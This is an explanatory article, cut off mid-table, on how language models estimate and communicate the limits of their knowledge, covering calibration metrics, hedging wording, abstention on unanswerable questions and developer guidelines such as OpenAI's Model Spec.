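# How AI systems should communicate the limits of their own knowledge

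## What an AI system may not know, and what users should be told

Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, tend to answer questions about medicines, tax rules, history and software in the same assured prose. Some of their answers are wrong, some rest on one poor source, and some of the questions have no known answer. Communicating the limits of a system's knowledge means telling the user which of these applies, in a form the user will understand correctly. Machine learning researchers work on this problem, as do psychologists who study how people read probabilities. Scientific bodies that report uncertain findings to governments faced it long before chatbots existed.

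A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and appends it, and the model computes again. Developers first train the model to predict the tokens in a very large body of existing text, then train it further on conversations and graded answers. The model acquires a good deal of knowledge this way, because storing facts helps it predict text such as encyclopedia articles. But a token's probability measures how expected the token is at that point in the text, not how likely the finished sentence is to be true, and a wrong date fits the grammar of a sentence as well as the right one.

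The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, gives an example in which a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word. MD5 is a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 digits and letters, called a hash, and in practice the only way to find the hash of a new text is to run the procedure. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can reproduce it from memory. OpenAI expects the model not to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", but the model can still write 32 plausible characters, and a user looking at the two replies can't tell which hash is remembered and which is invented. OpenAI wants the model to give the hash of "hello" plainly, but to admit that it doesn't know the hash of "gremlin" and point the user to a tool that computes it.

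Many current systems can run such a tool or search the web before they answer. This fills some gaps in their knowledge but also introduces new problems, because a web page may be wrong or a file may fail to open.

### Four limits

"I'm not sure" can mean at least four different things, and the user's best next step depends on which.

Suppose a user asks what year the bridge in their town opened. The year is on record somewhere, but the model's answer may be wrong. It would help the user to know roughly how often the model gets such questions right, and where to check the answer. A model's confidence is the probability that its answer is correct, whether a researcher measures it or the model states it.

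Nobody knows whether it will rain on a user's wedding day next June, and a better model wouldn't know either. A question is a known unknown when the system can recognise that it has no answer. The system should tell the user that nobody knows, so they don't search for an answer, but the user may still want to hear how often it rains there in June. Researchers call declining to answer abstention, and they test models for it separately from accuracy.

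In another of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The system cannot read the label, though anyone holding the bottle could. This is a scope limit, meaning a limit on what the system could know or check. The cutoff date of its training data is another. OpenAI rejects a bare "I can't answer that" as firmly as it rejects a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. The model should explain that the label is illegible in the photograph and ask for the pill's name, because the user can provide the missing information once they know what it is.

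The last limit is weak evidence, which may be sparse, poor in quality, or drawn from sources that disagree. An example in the same document shows how easily this limit can be missed. OpenAI says the model does well if, when asked for the population of Paraguay, it searches the web and reports an estimate of "approximately 6,972,807" for January 2025, which Worldometer derived from United Nations data. The model does badly if it gives the 2022 census count of 6,109,644 from memory, which OpenAI marks as probably out of date. But the two figures differ by 14%, far more than births and migration would plausibly add in about two years, so the sources probably disagree about how many people live in Paraguay. The model should tell a user who needs the number about that disagreement, and should not give a disputed estimate down to the last person.

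An AI system's knowledge may be limited in several ways on a single question. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the executives may not have told anyone their reasons, press reports may conflict, and the newest report may postdate the model's training. If the system only uses vague wording such as "might" or "it is hard to say", the user doesn't learn which of these limits apply and has nothing to act on.

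### Calibration

For the bridge question, where an answer exists and may be wrong, the usual standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. To check this, an evaluator collects every answer to which a model attached a probability of 80%. If there are 200 and 160 are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are right, it is overconfident, and if 190 are right, it is underconfident. The evaluator repeats the count at other levels, such as 60% and 90%. Calibration applies only to sets of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

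Measured calibration depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose 100 of those 200 answers are about medicine, of which 65 are right, and 100 are about geography, of which 95 are right. The total is still 160, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at 80%, but that figure is 15 points too high for a patient who relies on its medical answers.

A perfectly calibrated model can still give users no help in finding its errors. If a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers to distrust. A second model also gets 700 right, but it attaches 95% to half of its answers, of which 475 are right, and 45% to the other half, of which 225 are right. This model is calibrated too, but a user who double-checks only the 45% answers will catch 275 of the 300 errors by checking half of the material.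 The second model has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

The Brier score is a common measure that rewards both properties. It is the average, over all the answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model that always states 70% scores 0.21 and the one that sorts its answers scores about 0.15, although both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate.

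The word "confidence" means different things in different fields. In machine learning it is a probability, as above. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses it for a five-step rating of how well a finding is supported, and has a separate scale for likelihood, the probability that something happens or is true. For example, the likelihood that a coin lands heads is 50%, and the evidence for that figure is very strong, so someone using the IPCC's scale could have high confidence that heads has an even chance. But a machine learning model that predicts "heads" with 50% confidence is just guessing. When a chatbot writes "I have high confidence that the risk is low", a reader cannot tell which sense applies unless the designers have chosen one.

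### From the model to the reader

A well-calibrated probability inside an AI system helps users only if it is communicated to them. The model's state must track how often it is right, its words must accurately reflect that state, and the reader must interpret those words correctly. "State" here means whatever in the model separates the answers it tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Researchers can measure such differences without assuming that the model feels doubt.

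A model that is right about rural train connections 60% of the time can lead a traveller to trust it too much in three ways. Its internal probability for these answers may be too high, say 90%, in which case careful wording will only pass the error on. The internal probability may be a correct 60%, but the model writes "Take the 9:14 and change at the junction" without mentioning its uncertainty. Or the model may write that the 9:14 will "probably" make the connection, and the traveller takes "probably" to mean nine times in ten. The first problem calls for better training or better measurement, the second for a change in how the model writes, and the third for studies of how readers interpret such wording.

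Faithful expression means that the strength of a model's wording matches its measured confidence. This standard applies only to the wording, so a model that assigns an answer an internal probability of 95% and writes "almost certainly" has met it even if the answer turns out to be false. Users ultimately need appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. If developers train an overconfident model to hedge everything, readers may end up with roughly the right level of trust on average. Someone who measures only that average will miss both the overconfidence and the excessive hedging until one of them changes, for instance when a new version of the model drops the hedges.

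### What developers say they want

In its section on expressing uncertainty, the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that, as a rule of thumb, the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The greater the doubt and the worse the consequences of an error, the more the model should emphasize it. The section lists five causes of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intentions, questions with no definite answer, and predictions. The list omits weak evidence, but an example about the motive for a corporate takeover covers it. There the model should attribute the motive to reports and add that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI counts it as a violation either to state the motive as fact or to reply that it is all speculation and hard to say.

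OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking penalises needless hedging. On the "hello" question, an answer that prefixes the correct string with "If I remember correctly" is marked as having minor issues. The ranking does not settle when a model should hedge or abstain, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the next. For illustration, the five outcomes could be given values of 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2. If its probability estimates are accurate, a model that maximises expected value should then abstain when its probability of being right is below about 38%, hedge from there to about 88%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer is valued at −10 instead, as it might be for a drug dose, the threshold for a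 plain answer rises to about 98%.

OpenAI prefers ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "If my information is up to date", and tells the model not to give percentages or confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks. OpenAI gives no reason in this section for preferring words to numbers. When a quantity is uncertain, the model should round it or give a range. For the number of extinct species of large Ice Age animals, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable, while "127" is a violation. The whole section is a guideline, the weakest level of instruction in the document, so context alone can override it.

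OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on false premises. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values and retired most of its detailed style guidance. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Newsroom America does not mention the ranking of confident, hedged and absent answers, so it is safest to cite the ranking as OpenAI's position of October 2025, though it may well survive in substance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the old and new texts and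 found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, places honesty among the ethical commitments that should generally prevail over helpfulness, but it also rejects help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind. It warns that a model trained on a crude rule, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that does not serve the person, may come to care more about covering itself than about the user's needs. A fixed disclaimer on every medical answer seems open to the same objection. The document concedes that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rule-following. This is a considerable drawback for statements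 of uncertainty, because an evaluator can score answers against a ranking fairly mechanically, but to score judgement must first decide what good judgement would have been.

Both documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, and again with the 2026 revision, that its production models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge something similar about Claude. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests OpenAI built to check for gaps between the *Model Spec* and its models' behaviour. That behaviour also changes for other reasons. In March 2026 OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models to produce fewer unnecessary caveats, and credited user feedback for the change. Users who report that caveats annoy them are poorly placed to say which caveats were warranted, since that depends on how often the answers were wrong.

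## Measuring a model's confidence and whether its words follow it

Before a model can admit doubt in the right places, its developers need to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Nobody has checked the answer when the model gives it, so they need signals that they can observe at that moment and that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers mainly use four: the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the agreement among repeated answers, the percentage confidence the model gives on request, and how little it hedges.

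### Where the estimate comes from

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can record its token probabilities, which are easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions. A model that has to reply with one letter might give A 8%, B 60%, C 8% and D 4%, with the other 20% spread over tokens that aren't options. Dividing B's 60% by the four letters' combined 80% gives B a confidence of 75%. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) use this calculation in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

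The same probabilities are much harder to use in ordinary prose. If the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931", it may give each of the first four words a probability of 95% and the year only 40%. A common shortcut is to average over the words, which gives 84%, even though the year is the only word that matters to the user. The average also falls when the model splits probability between "opened in" and "dates from", which are equally true.

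Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem. Most systems pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An evaluator can ask about the bridge ten times, in separate conversations, and count how often each answer appears. If seven answers say 1931, two say 1934 and one says 1913, the model's confidence in 1931 is 70%. Free-text answers with the same meaning can be worded differently ("1931", "It opened in the spring of 1931"), so a second model has to group them by meaning before the evaluator counts them.

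Some methods use the whole spread of answers instead of just the share of the most common one. Semantic entropy, one of the methods compared in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), adds up −p ln p over the groups of answers, where p is each group's share. The bridge answers, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, score 0.80. If all three dissenting answers had been 1934, the score would be 0.61 because the answers would be less scattered, even though 1931 would still have 70%. Ten identical answers score 0.

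Ten answers are a small sample. If a model would say 1931 in 70% of a long run of answers, about three in ten sets of ten will contain it either at most five times or at least nine times. Agreement also measures consistency rather than truth. If a widely copied local history gives the wrong year, the model may repeat that year in all ten answers.

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer and a confidence percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens to the reply. But the model generates the percentage like any other text, so it may not agree with the model's token probabilities or with what it would answer on a second attempt. Wang and Zhang describe a more demanding version, in which the model lists several candidate answers and "none of the above", with percentages that add up to 100. This prevents the model from giving each candidate 95%. A reply might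 put 1931 at 55%, 1934 at 20%, 1913 at 5% and none of these at 20%.

The last signal is the wording of the answer. To score "It probably opened in 1931", an evaluator has to convert "probably" into a number, using a fixed table of phrases, a large language model or a small model trained for the task. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. With a scoring prompt from earlier research, GPT-5 took 638 seconds and cost about $3 to score the answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard, short factual questions. A small model that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings took 1.3 seconds and cost next to nothing. It was also more accurate, with a typical error of about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 for GPT-5. Readers disagree about what "probably" means, so any number assigned to it is an average across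 readers.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's internal numbers, which many commercial services hide | Almost none |
| Agreement among ten answers | Text only | Nine more answers, plus a comparison of their meanings |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens |
| Hedges | Text only, plus a converter from phrases to numbers | Almost none with a small converter |

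### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the check on calibration into one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten points wide. For each bin the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

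$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and an ECE of 0.20 means confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A signal that carries no information scores 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one scores 1.

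The two models from the previous section, which each got 700 of 1,000 answers right, show why an evaluator needs both numbers. The table adds a third model, which sorts its answers just as well as the second but states much lower percentages.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on one half, 45% on the other | 0 | 0.80 |
| 55% on one half, 5% on the other | 0.40 | 0.80 |

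Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Anyone with a few hundred marked answers can see that the third model's figures are 40 points too low and add 40 to each. No such correction helps the model that always states 70%, because it gives the same figure for right and wrong answers. A developer who has marked answers from the intended use should therefore choose a signal mainly by its AUROC. Most users have to take the stated numbers at face value, so they also need a low ECE.

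### How the signals compare

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that use only a model's text. They ran them on four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini), with 500 questions from each of four datasets. Methods that needed repeated answers used five. Three of the datasets require free-text answers. These are TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). GPT-5.1 marked the answers. Some of the averages over these three datasets and the four models are below.

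| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One stated percentage | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Percentages over several candidates | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The same, combined over five runs | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Hedges in one answer | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Hedges, combined over five runs | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Agreement with five other answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The candidate list performs well for the little computation it needs. A single reply with percentages for several candidates did slightly better on both AUROC and ECE than semantic entropy, which needs five extra answers. Some elaborate methods didn't perform well enough to justify their extra computation. One method, in which ten copies of the model each answer, deliberate and vote, reached an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.16, both worse than five runs of the candidate list. The ECE figures for agreement methods should be read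 with some caution, because many of these methods don't produce a probability. Wang and Zhang had to convert their scores, and set aside 50 questions per dataset for this kind of tuning.

SteerConf shows how far AUROC and ECE can diverge. It asks the same question under several prompts, from very cautious to very confident, then multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of how stable the confidence and the answer were across prompts. It had the highest average AUROC of all the methods. But for GPT-5 mini on CoQA, where the model got 96% of the answers right, its ECE was 0.44. With accuracy that high, an error that large must mean the scores were far too low, which is unsurprising, since multiplying by numbers below 1 lowers a score. On the same dataset, asking for a single percentage gave an ECE of 0.01, because a model that is nearly always right and states high confidence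 is well calibrated. But the AUROC of those percentages was only 0.68, so they were less useful for finding the few errors.

Averages over models also hide large differences between them. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B got about 26% of the answers right and had an ECE of 0.64 when it gave its confidence as a single percentage, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. GPT-5 mini's ECE on the same dataset was 0.12.

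Terranova and colleagues compared all four signals on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models came from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families. Each model answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed in order by agreement among ten answers, hedges and stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five, and the methods that rely on the model's own words sometimes gave the chosen answer a probability below 25%, even though the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

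Models were best calibrated in English overall, and English's lead in ECE was statistically significant over every language except French. Models also answer more accurately in English, which explains part of the gap, but language still made a difference after Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A developer who has tested a model's confidence only in English can't assume the same thresholds will work in Hindi or Japanese.

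The strong result for token probabilities probably doesn't extend to chat. Terranova and colleagues also gave five of the models 500 questions per language without the answer options. Averaged token probabilities had an ECE of 0.54, slightly worse than 0.49 for hedges. Neither signal was much use, because both had an AUROC of about 0.56 and the models got only about a quarter of the answers right. Even on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities became less well calibrated when the prompt showed examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge as well, with their ECE rising from 0.11 to 0.28.

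Terranova and colleagues found hedges better calibrated than percentages, while Wang and Zhang found them slightly worse. The prompts may explain much of this difference. Wang and Zhang had the models reason before stating a percentage, whereas Terranova and colleagues told them not to give any explanation. The studies also converted hedges into numbers differently, one with a set list of expressions and the other by matching each hedge to similar phrases that native speakers had rated. Neither study is a good basis for concluding that hedges are better calibrated than percentages or the reverse, and the comparison doesn't show whether users understand hedges or percentages better.

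None of this work covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in December 2026. The most recent commercial model in the two comparisons is GPT-5 mini. Tao and colleagues included the full GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Because calibration varied so much between models of the same period, the rankings are best used as a list of methods to try on a new model, and the numbers will need to be measured again for that model.

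### Scoring faithful expression

A developer may have a good estimate of a model's confidence and still ship a model whose wording doesn't reflect it. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva raised this problem in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They compared how decisively a model words its claims with how consistently it gives the same answer when asked again. According to Tao and colleagues, the hedges did not match this consistency with any prompt the researchers used.

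Later work scores a sentence on the same principle. Call the measured confidence C and the strength of the wording D, both between 0 and 1. The score is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Researchers often estimate C from how well a model's repeated answers agree, and usually get D from a language model that imitates human ratings of how sure a sentence sounds. In the bridge example, C is 0.7. "It opened in 1931" sounds certain, so D is about 1 and the score is 0.7. If readers take "It probably opened in 1931" to mean 70%, that sentence scores 1. "I have no idea, maybe 1931" might have a D of 0.2, which would give it a score of 0.5.

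To score a whole dataset, researchers average across confidence levels so that many high-confidence answers don't dominate. A model can still score high even if its wording never changes. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it words every answer at a strength of 0.5, its wording will differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, for a score of 0.75. If its confidence only ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 and it words every answer at 0.75, it will score above 0.92. A correlation between wording and confidence is better evidence that the wording follows the confidence.

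### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before their final answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined the wording of those steps in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, a smaller 8-billion-parameter version of it, and QwQ-32B, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, law, multi-step puzzles and very hard expert questions. They measured the model's confidence at each step from its hidden states (its internal activations), from its token probabilities, and from ten new continuations generated from the same point.

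The small DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the measure of confidence. Gani and colleagues call this moderate, but a model whose wording never varied could score as high, so the correlations are more informative. Averaged over whole chains of reasoning, the strength of the wording had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability measure and only 0.10 with agreement among resampled continuations. The wording therefore appears to follow the model's confidence fairly well when confidence is measured by token probabilities, but hardly at all when it is measured by resampling. The higher correlation may overstate the match, because token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the phrasing is.

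The small DeepSeek model also shows why a developer should check the confidence itself before blaming the wording. It got 63% of the competition mathematics problems right but only 6% of the expert questions, while the strength of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. The wording was broadly in line with the model's measured confidence, which was far too high on the expert questions, at 0.65 or above on all three measures.

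Training a model to reason can make it sound less sure without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, the strength of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence measured from the hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The score for faithful expression fell from 0.82 to 0.53. A Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern. The trained versions questioned and corrected themselves more often in their reasoning. The phrases they used to do this may serve mainly to start another check. If so, a reader who takes them as reports of doubt will underestimate the model's confidence.

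These scores cover the reasoning steps, but many users read only the final answer, where models may express their confidence more accurately. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 hedged its SimpleQA answers more accurately when it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question than when it wrote none.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model could use "perhaps" differently from its readers and still be informative if it always used the word at about the same level of confidence, because a developer could then translate the word into that level. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and several sizes of Qwen3, on questions from 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, measured by repeated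 sampling, over all the sentences that contained the phrase. They treated sentences without a hedge as one more category.

Within one dataset, a phrase's average confidence on some questions predicted the confidence behind it on others reasonably well, with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. Between datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a table translating phrases into confidence levels, if built on trivia questions, could be off by 26 points on average on another kind of task.

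The confidence behind each phrase also differed little from one phrase to another. Liu and Cohan measured this spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It ranged from 0.08, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.29, for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model's phrases averaged a confidence of 0.80, a spread of 0.08 would place most of them within about 0.06 of that average. The Gemini 3 models' low error between datasets, 0.12 or 0.13, is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the confidence behind a phrase is easy to predict when all phrases have nearly the same confidence.

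The models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For most models, the rank correlation between one dataset and another was about 0.7 or higher, where 1 means an identical order. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedges, but not much from its choice between "possibly" and "I think". Developers whose product needs several distinct levels of confidence will have to define the levels and assign the words themselves.

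### Prompting and rewriting

The easiest fix is to instruct the model to hedge when uncertain, but the effect depends heavily on the model. When Tao and colleagues added this instruction on SimpleQA, the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's hedges fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and their AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's hedges barely changed, with ECE staying at 0.47 and AUROC going from 0.50 to 0.53. Yet when GPT-5 was asked to state its confidence as a percentage, its AUROC was 0.72. It could therefore produce a signal that partly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but its hedges did not convey that signal.

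Tao and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yona, Aharoni and Geva, but they compared a model's hedges with whether its answers were correct, while the earlier study compared hedges with the model's own consistency. An instruction could make a model hedge on hard topics, where it is often wrong, without making it hedge on the particular answers it gives inconsistently.

Gani and colleagues tried a stronger prompt, which tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. This prompt had improved faithful expression in models without long reasoning, but in reasoning models it raised accuracy and left faithful expression almost unchanged, whichever measure of confidence they used. Liu and Cohan tested a similar prompt on four models and found that it made hedging phrases less distinct. The spread between the phrases fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from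 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another approach takes the choice of words away from the model that answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. "Retrieval" usually means that a system looks up documents, but this one looks up hedging phrases. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the system estimates its confidence, for example from the share of answers with the most common meaning. If 14 answers agree, the estimate is 70%.
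2. The system corrects the estimate using marked answers to other questions. If answers with 70% agreement have been right only 55% of the time, the target becomes 55%.
3. It searches a list of phrases, each with ratings of how confident it sounds, and retrieves the five closest to the target.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those phrases.

Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-31B. When they estimated confidence from agreement, the calibration error of the wording fell by 50% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 45% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). When they fitted the correction on one dataset and used it on another, the reductions ranged from 30% to 62%. The system also did better than both an instruction to hedge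 and a version in which the rewriting model received the target but no phrases.

The evaluation is partly circular, however, because the same three small language models rated how confident each phrase on the list sounded and judged the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues checked these judges against human ratings, but they didn't test the rewritten answers on human readers. The system also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 20 answers to produce one.

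Here, "faithfulness" means a match between wording and the model's measured confidence, though Yeh and colleagues use it for a match between wording and correctness. In the example above, the system deliberately words an answer to convey 55% confidence when the model's measured confidence is 70%. That counts as a 15-point error in faithfulness, but it gives the reader a better idea of how far to trust the answer. Whenever a developer knows that a model's confidence is too high, the wording should convey the corrected figure.

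Developers who can retrain a model may not need a separate rewriting step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to match its wording to its confidence. After training, the wording matched even when confidence was low, whereas the original model's wording had consistently failed to match at that level.

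## Recognising what cannot be answered and telling the user why

The confidence signals in the previous section estimate whether an answer is right, on the assumption that a right answer exists. Suppose a user asks why the mayor boycotted the opening of the town bridge, when the mayor actually cut the ribbon. A model may reply ten times out of ten that the mayor objected to the cost, because that is a common reason in such stories. To catch questions like this, a system must also estimate whether the question has an answer it could give, a property researchers call answerability.

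### Correctness and answerability

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured both properties on the same questions from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no settled answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. Five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered up to 300 questions, half of them answerable. Wagner sorted the results into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. Wagner then tested whether simple classifiers could distinguish the groups using either the model's token probabilities or its hidden states just before it began to answer.

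The average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, show the pattern. The scores are standardised, so 0 is roughly average.

| Signal | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability from hidden states | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it is about as low for wrong answers as for unanswerable questions. The answerability score picks out unanswerable questions but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Across the five models, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones with only 0.54 to 0.67. Hidden states reached 0.97 to 0.99 at identifying unanswerable questions. A system with a single confidence threshold may therefore be right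 to withhold an answer but unable to tell the user why.

The figures for hidden states are inflated because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are also worded differently from its answerable ones. A classifier given only the question's words reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. There the word-only classifier fell to 0.59, and classifiers trained on hidden states fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Token probabilities were close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58; the models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones.

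A system can use both signals by answering only when each clears its own threshold. In Wagner's test, Llama-3.1-8B was meant to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and withhold at least half of its wrong answers. With two thresholds it still gave 12 of its 16 right answers, compared with 5 when it used confidence alone. Because the sample is so small, the true advantage could be much smaller. Merging the signals into one score let through 13 of the 16, but the merged score doesn't show which problem the system had met.

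Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. Everyone else can ask the model whether it can answer the question. On SelfAware, this worked fairly well for Gemma (0.88) and Llama (0.81) but poorly for the three Qwen models (0.61 to 0.66).

### A gap in the question or a gap in the model

When a system withholds an answer, the user needs to know whether the problem lies in the question or in the model. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, distinguish data uncertainty, where the question is ambiguous or lacks information, from model uncertainty, where the question has a definite answer that the model can't reach. The system should ask the user a question in the first case and run a search or calculation in the second.

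Ren and colleagues built UA-Bench, a benchmark of over 3,500 questions, and tested 18 models on it without tools. A model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was faulty, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was beyond its own limits. They scored each label with F1, which combines how many cases a model catches with how often its label is correct, on a scale up to 100. Most models were reasonably good at spotting faulty questions but much less reliable at recognising their own limits. On questions that normally require a web search, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for faulty questions and 29 for its own limits.

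Reasoning often made models worse at recognising their own limits. On the mathematics questions, the version of Qwen3-235B without long reasoning scored 84.8 for this and the reasoning version scored 0, although their accuracy was nearly the same. However, GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, scored 89.5. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn to act as if a solution exists, and describe the question as faulty when they fail to find one. A user who is told that a clear question is ambiguous will waste time rewording it. Asking models why they couldn't answer doesn't appear to reduce accuracy, which was about the same as when they could simply say "I don't know".

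"Data uncertainty" is still too broad a category for choosing a reply, because it includes both questions that lack a detail and questions that nobody can answer. Asking the user helps only with the first kind. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) separates three reasons a question can't be answered: the question omits something, the supplied document omits it, or nobody knows. The researchers trained detectors on the hidden states of six open models. Detectors trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems worked on another (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), and detectors for incomplete documents also worked across sets (0.77 to 0.90). Detectors trained on known unknowns from the SelfAware dataset did little better than guessing on one of the mathematics sets. In some models this difference shrinks once the researchers control for wording, so it is unclear whether models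 represent the three reasons separately. Either way, a developer should test a detector on every kind of unanswerable question that users are likely to ask.

### Sorting questions and choosing a reply

A system can work through the cases below in order and stop at the first that applies. The last row covers reports on finished tasks.

| Case | Example | What to do | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
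| A file or fact the system could not see | "Does the attached lease let me sublet?" The file won't open. | Ask for the missing part | "I couldn't open the lease, so I don't know what it allows. Could you paste the clause on subletting?" |
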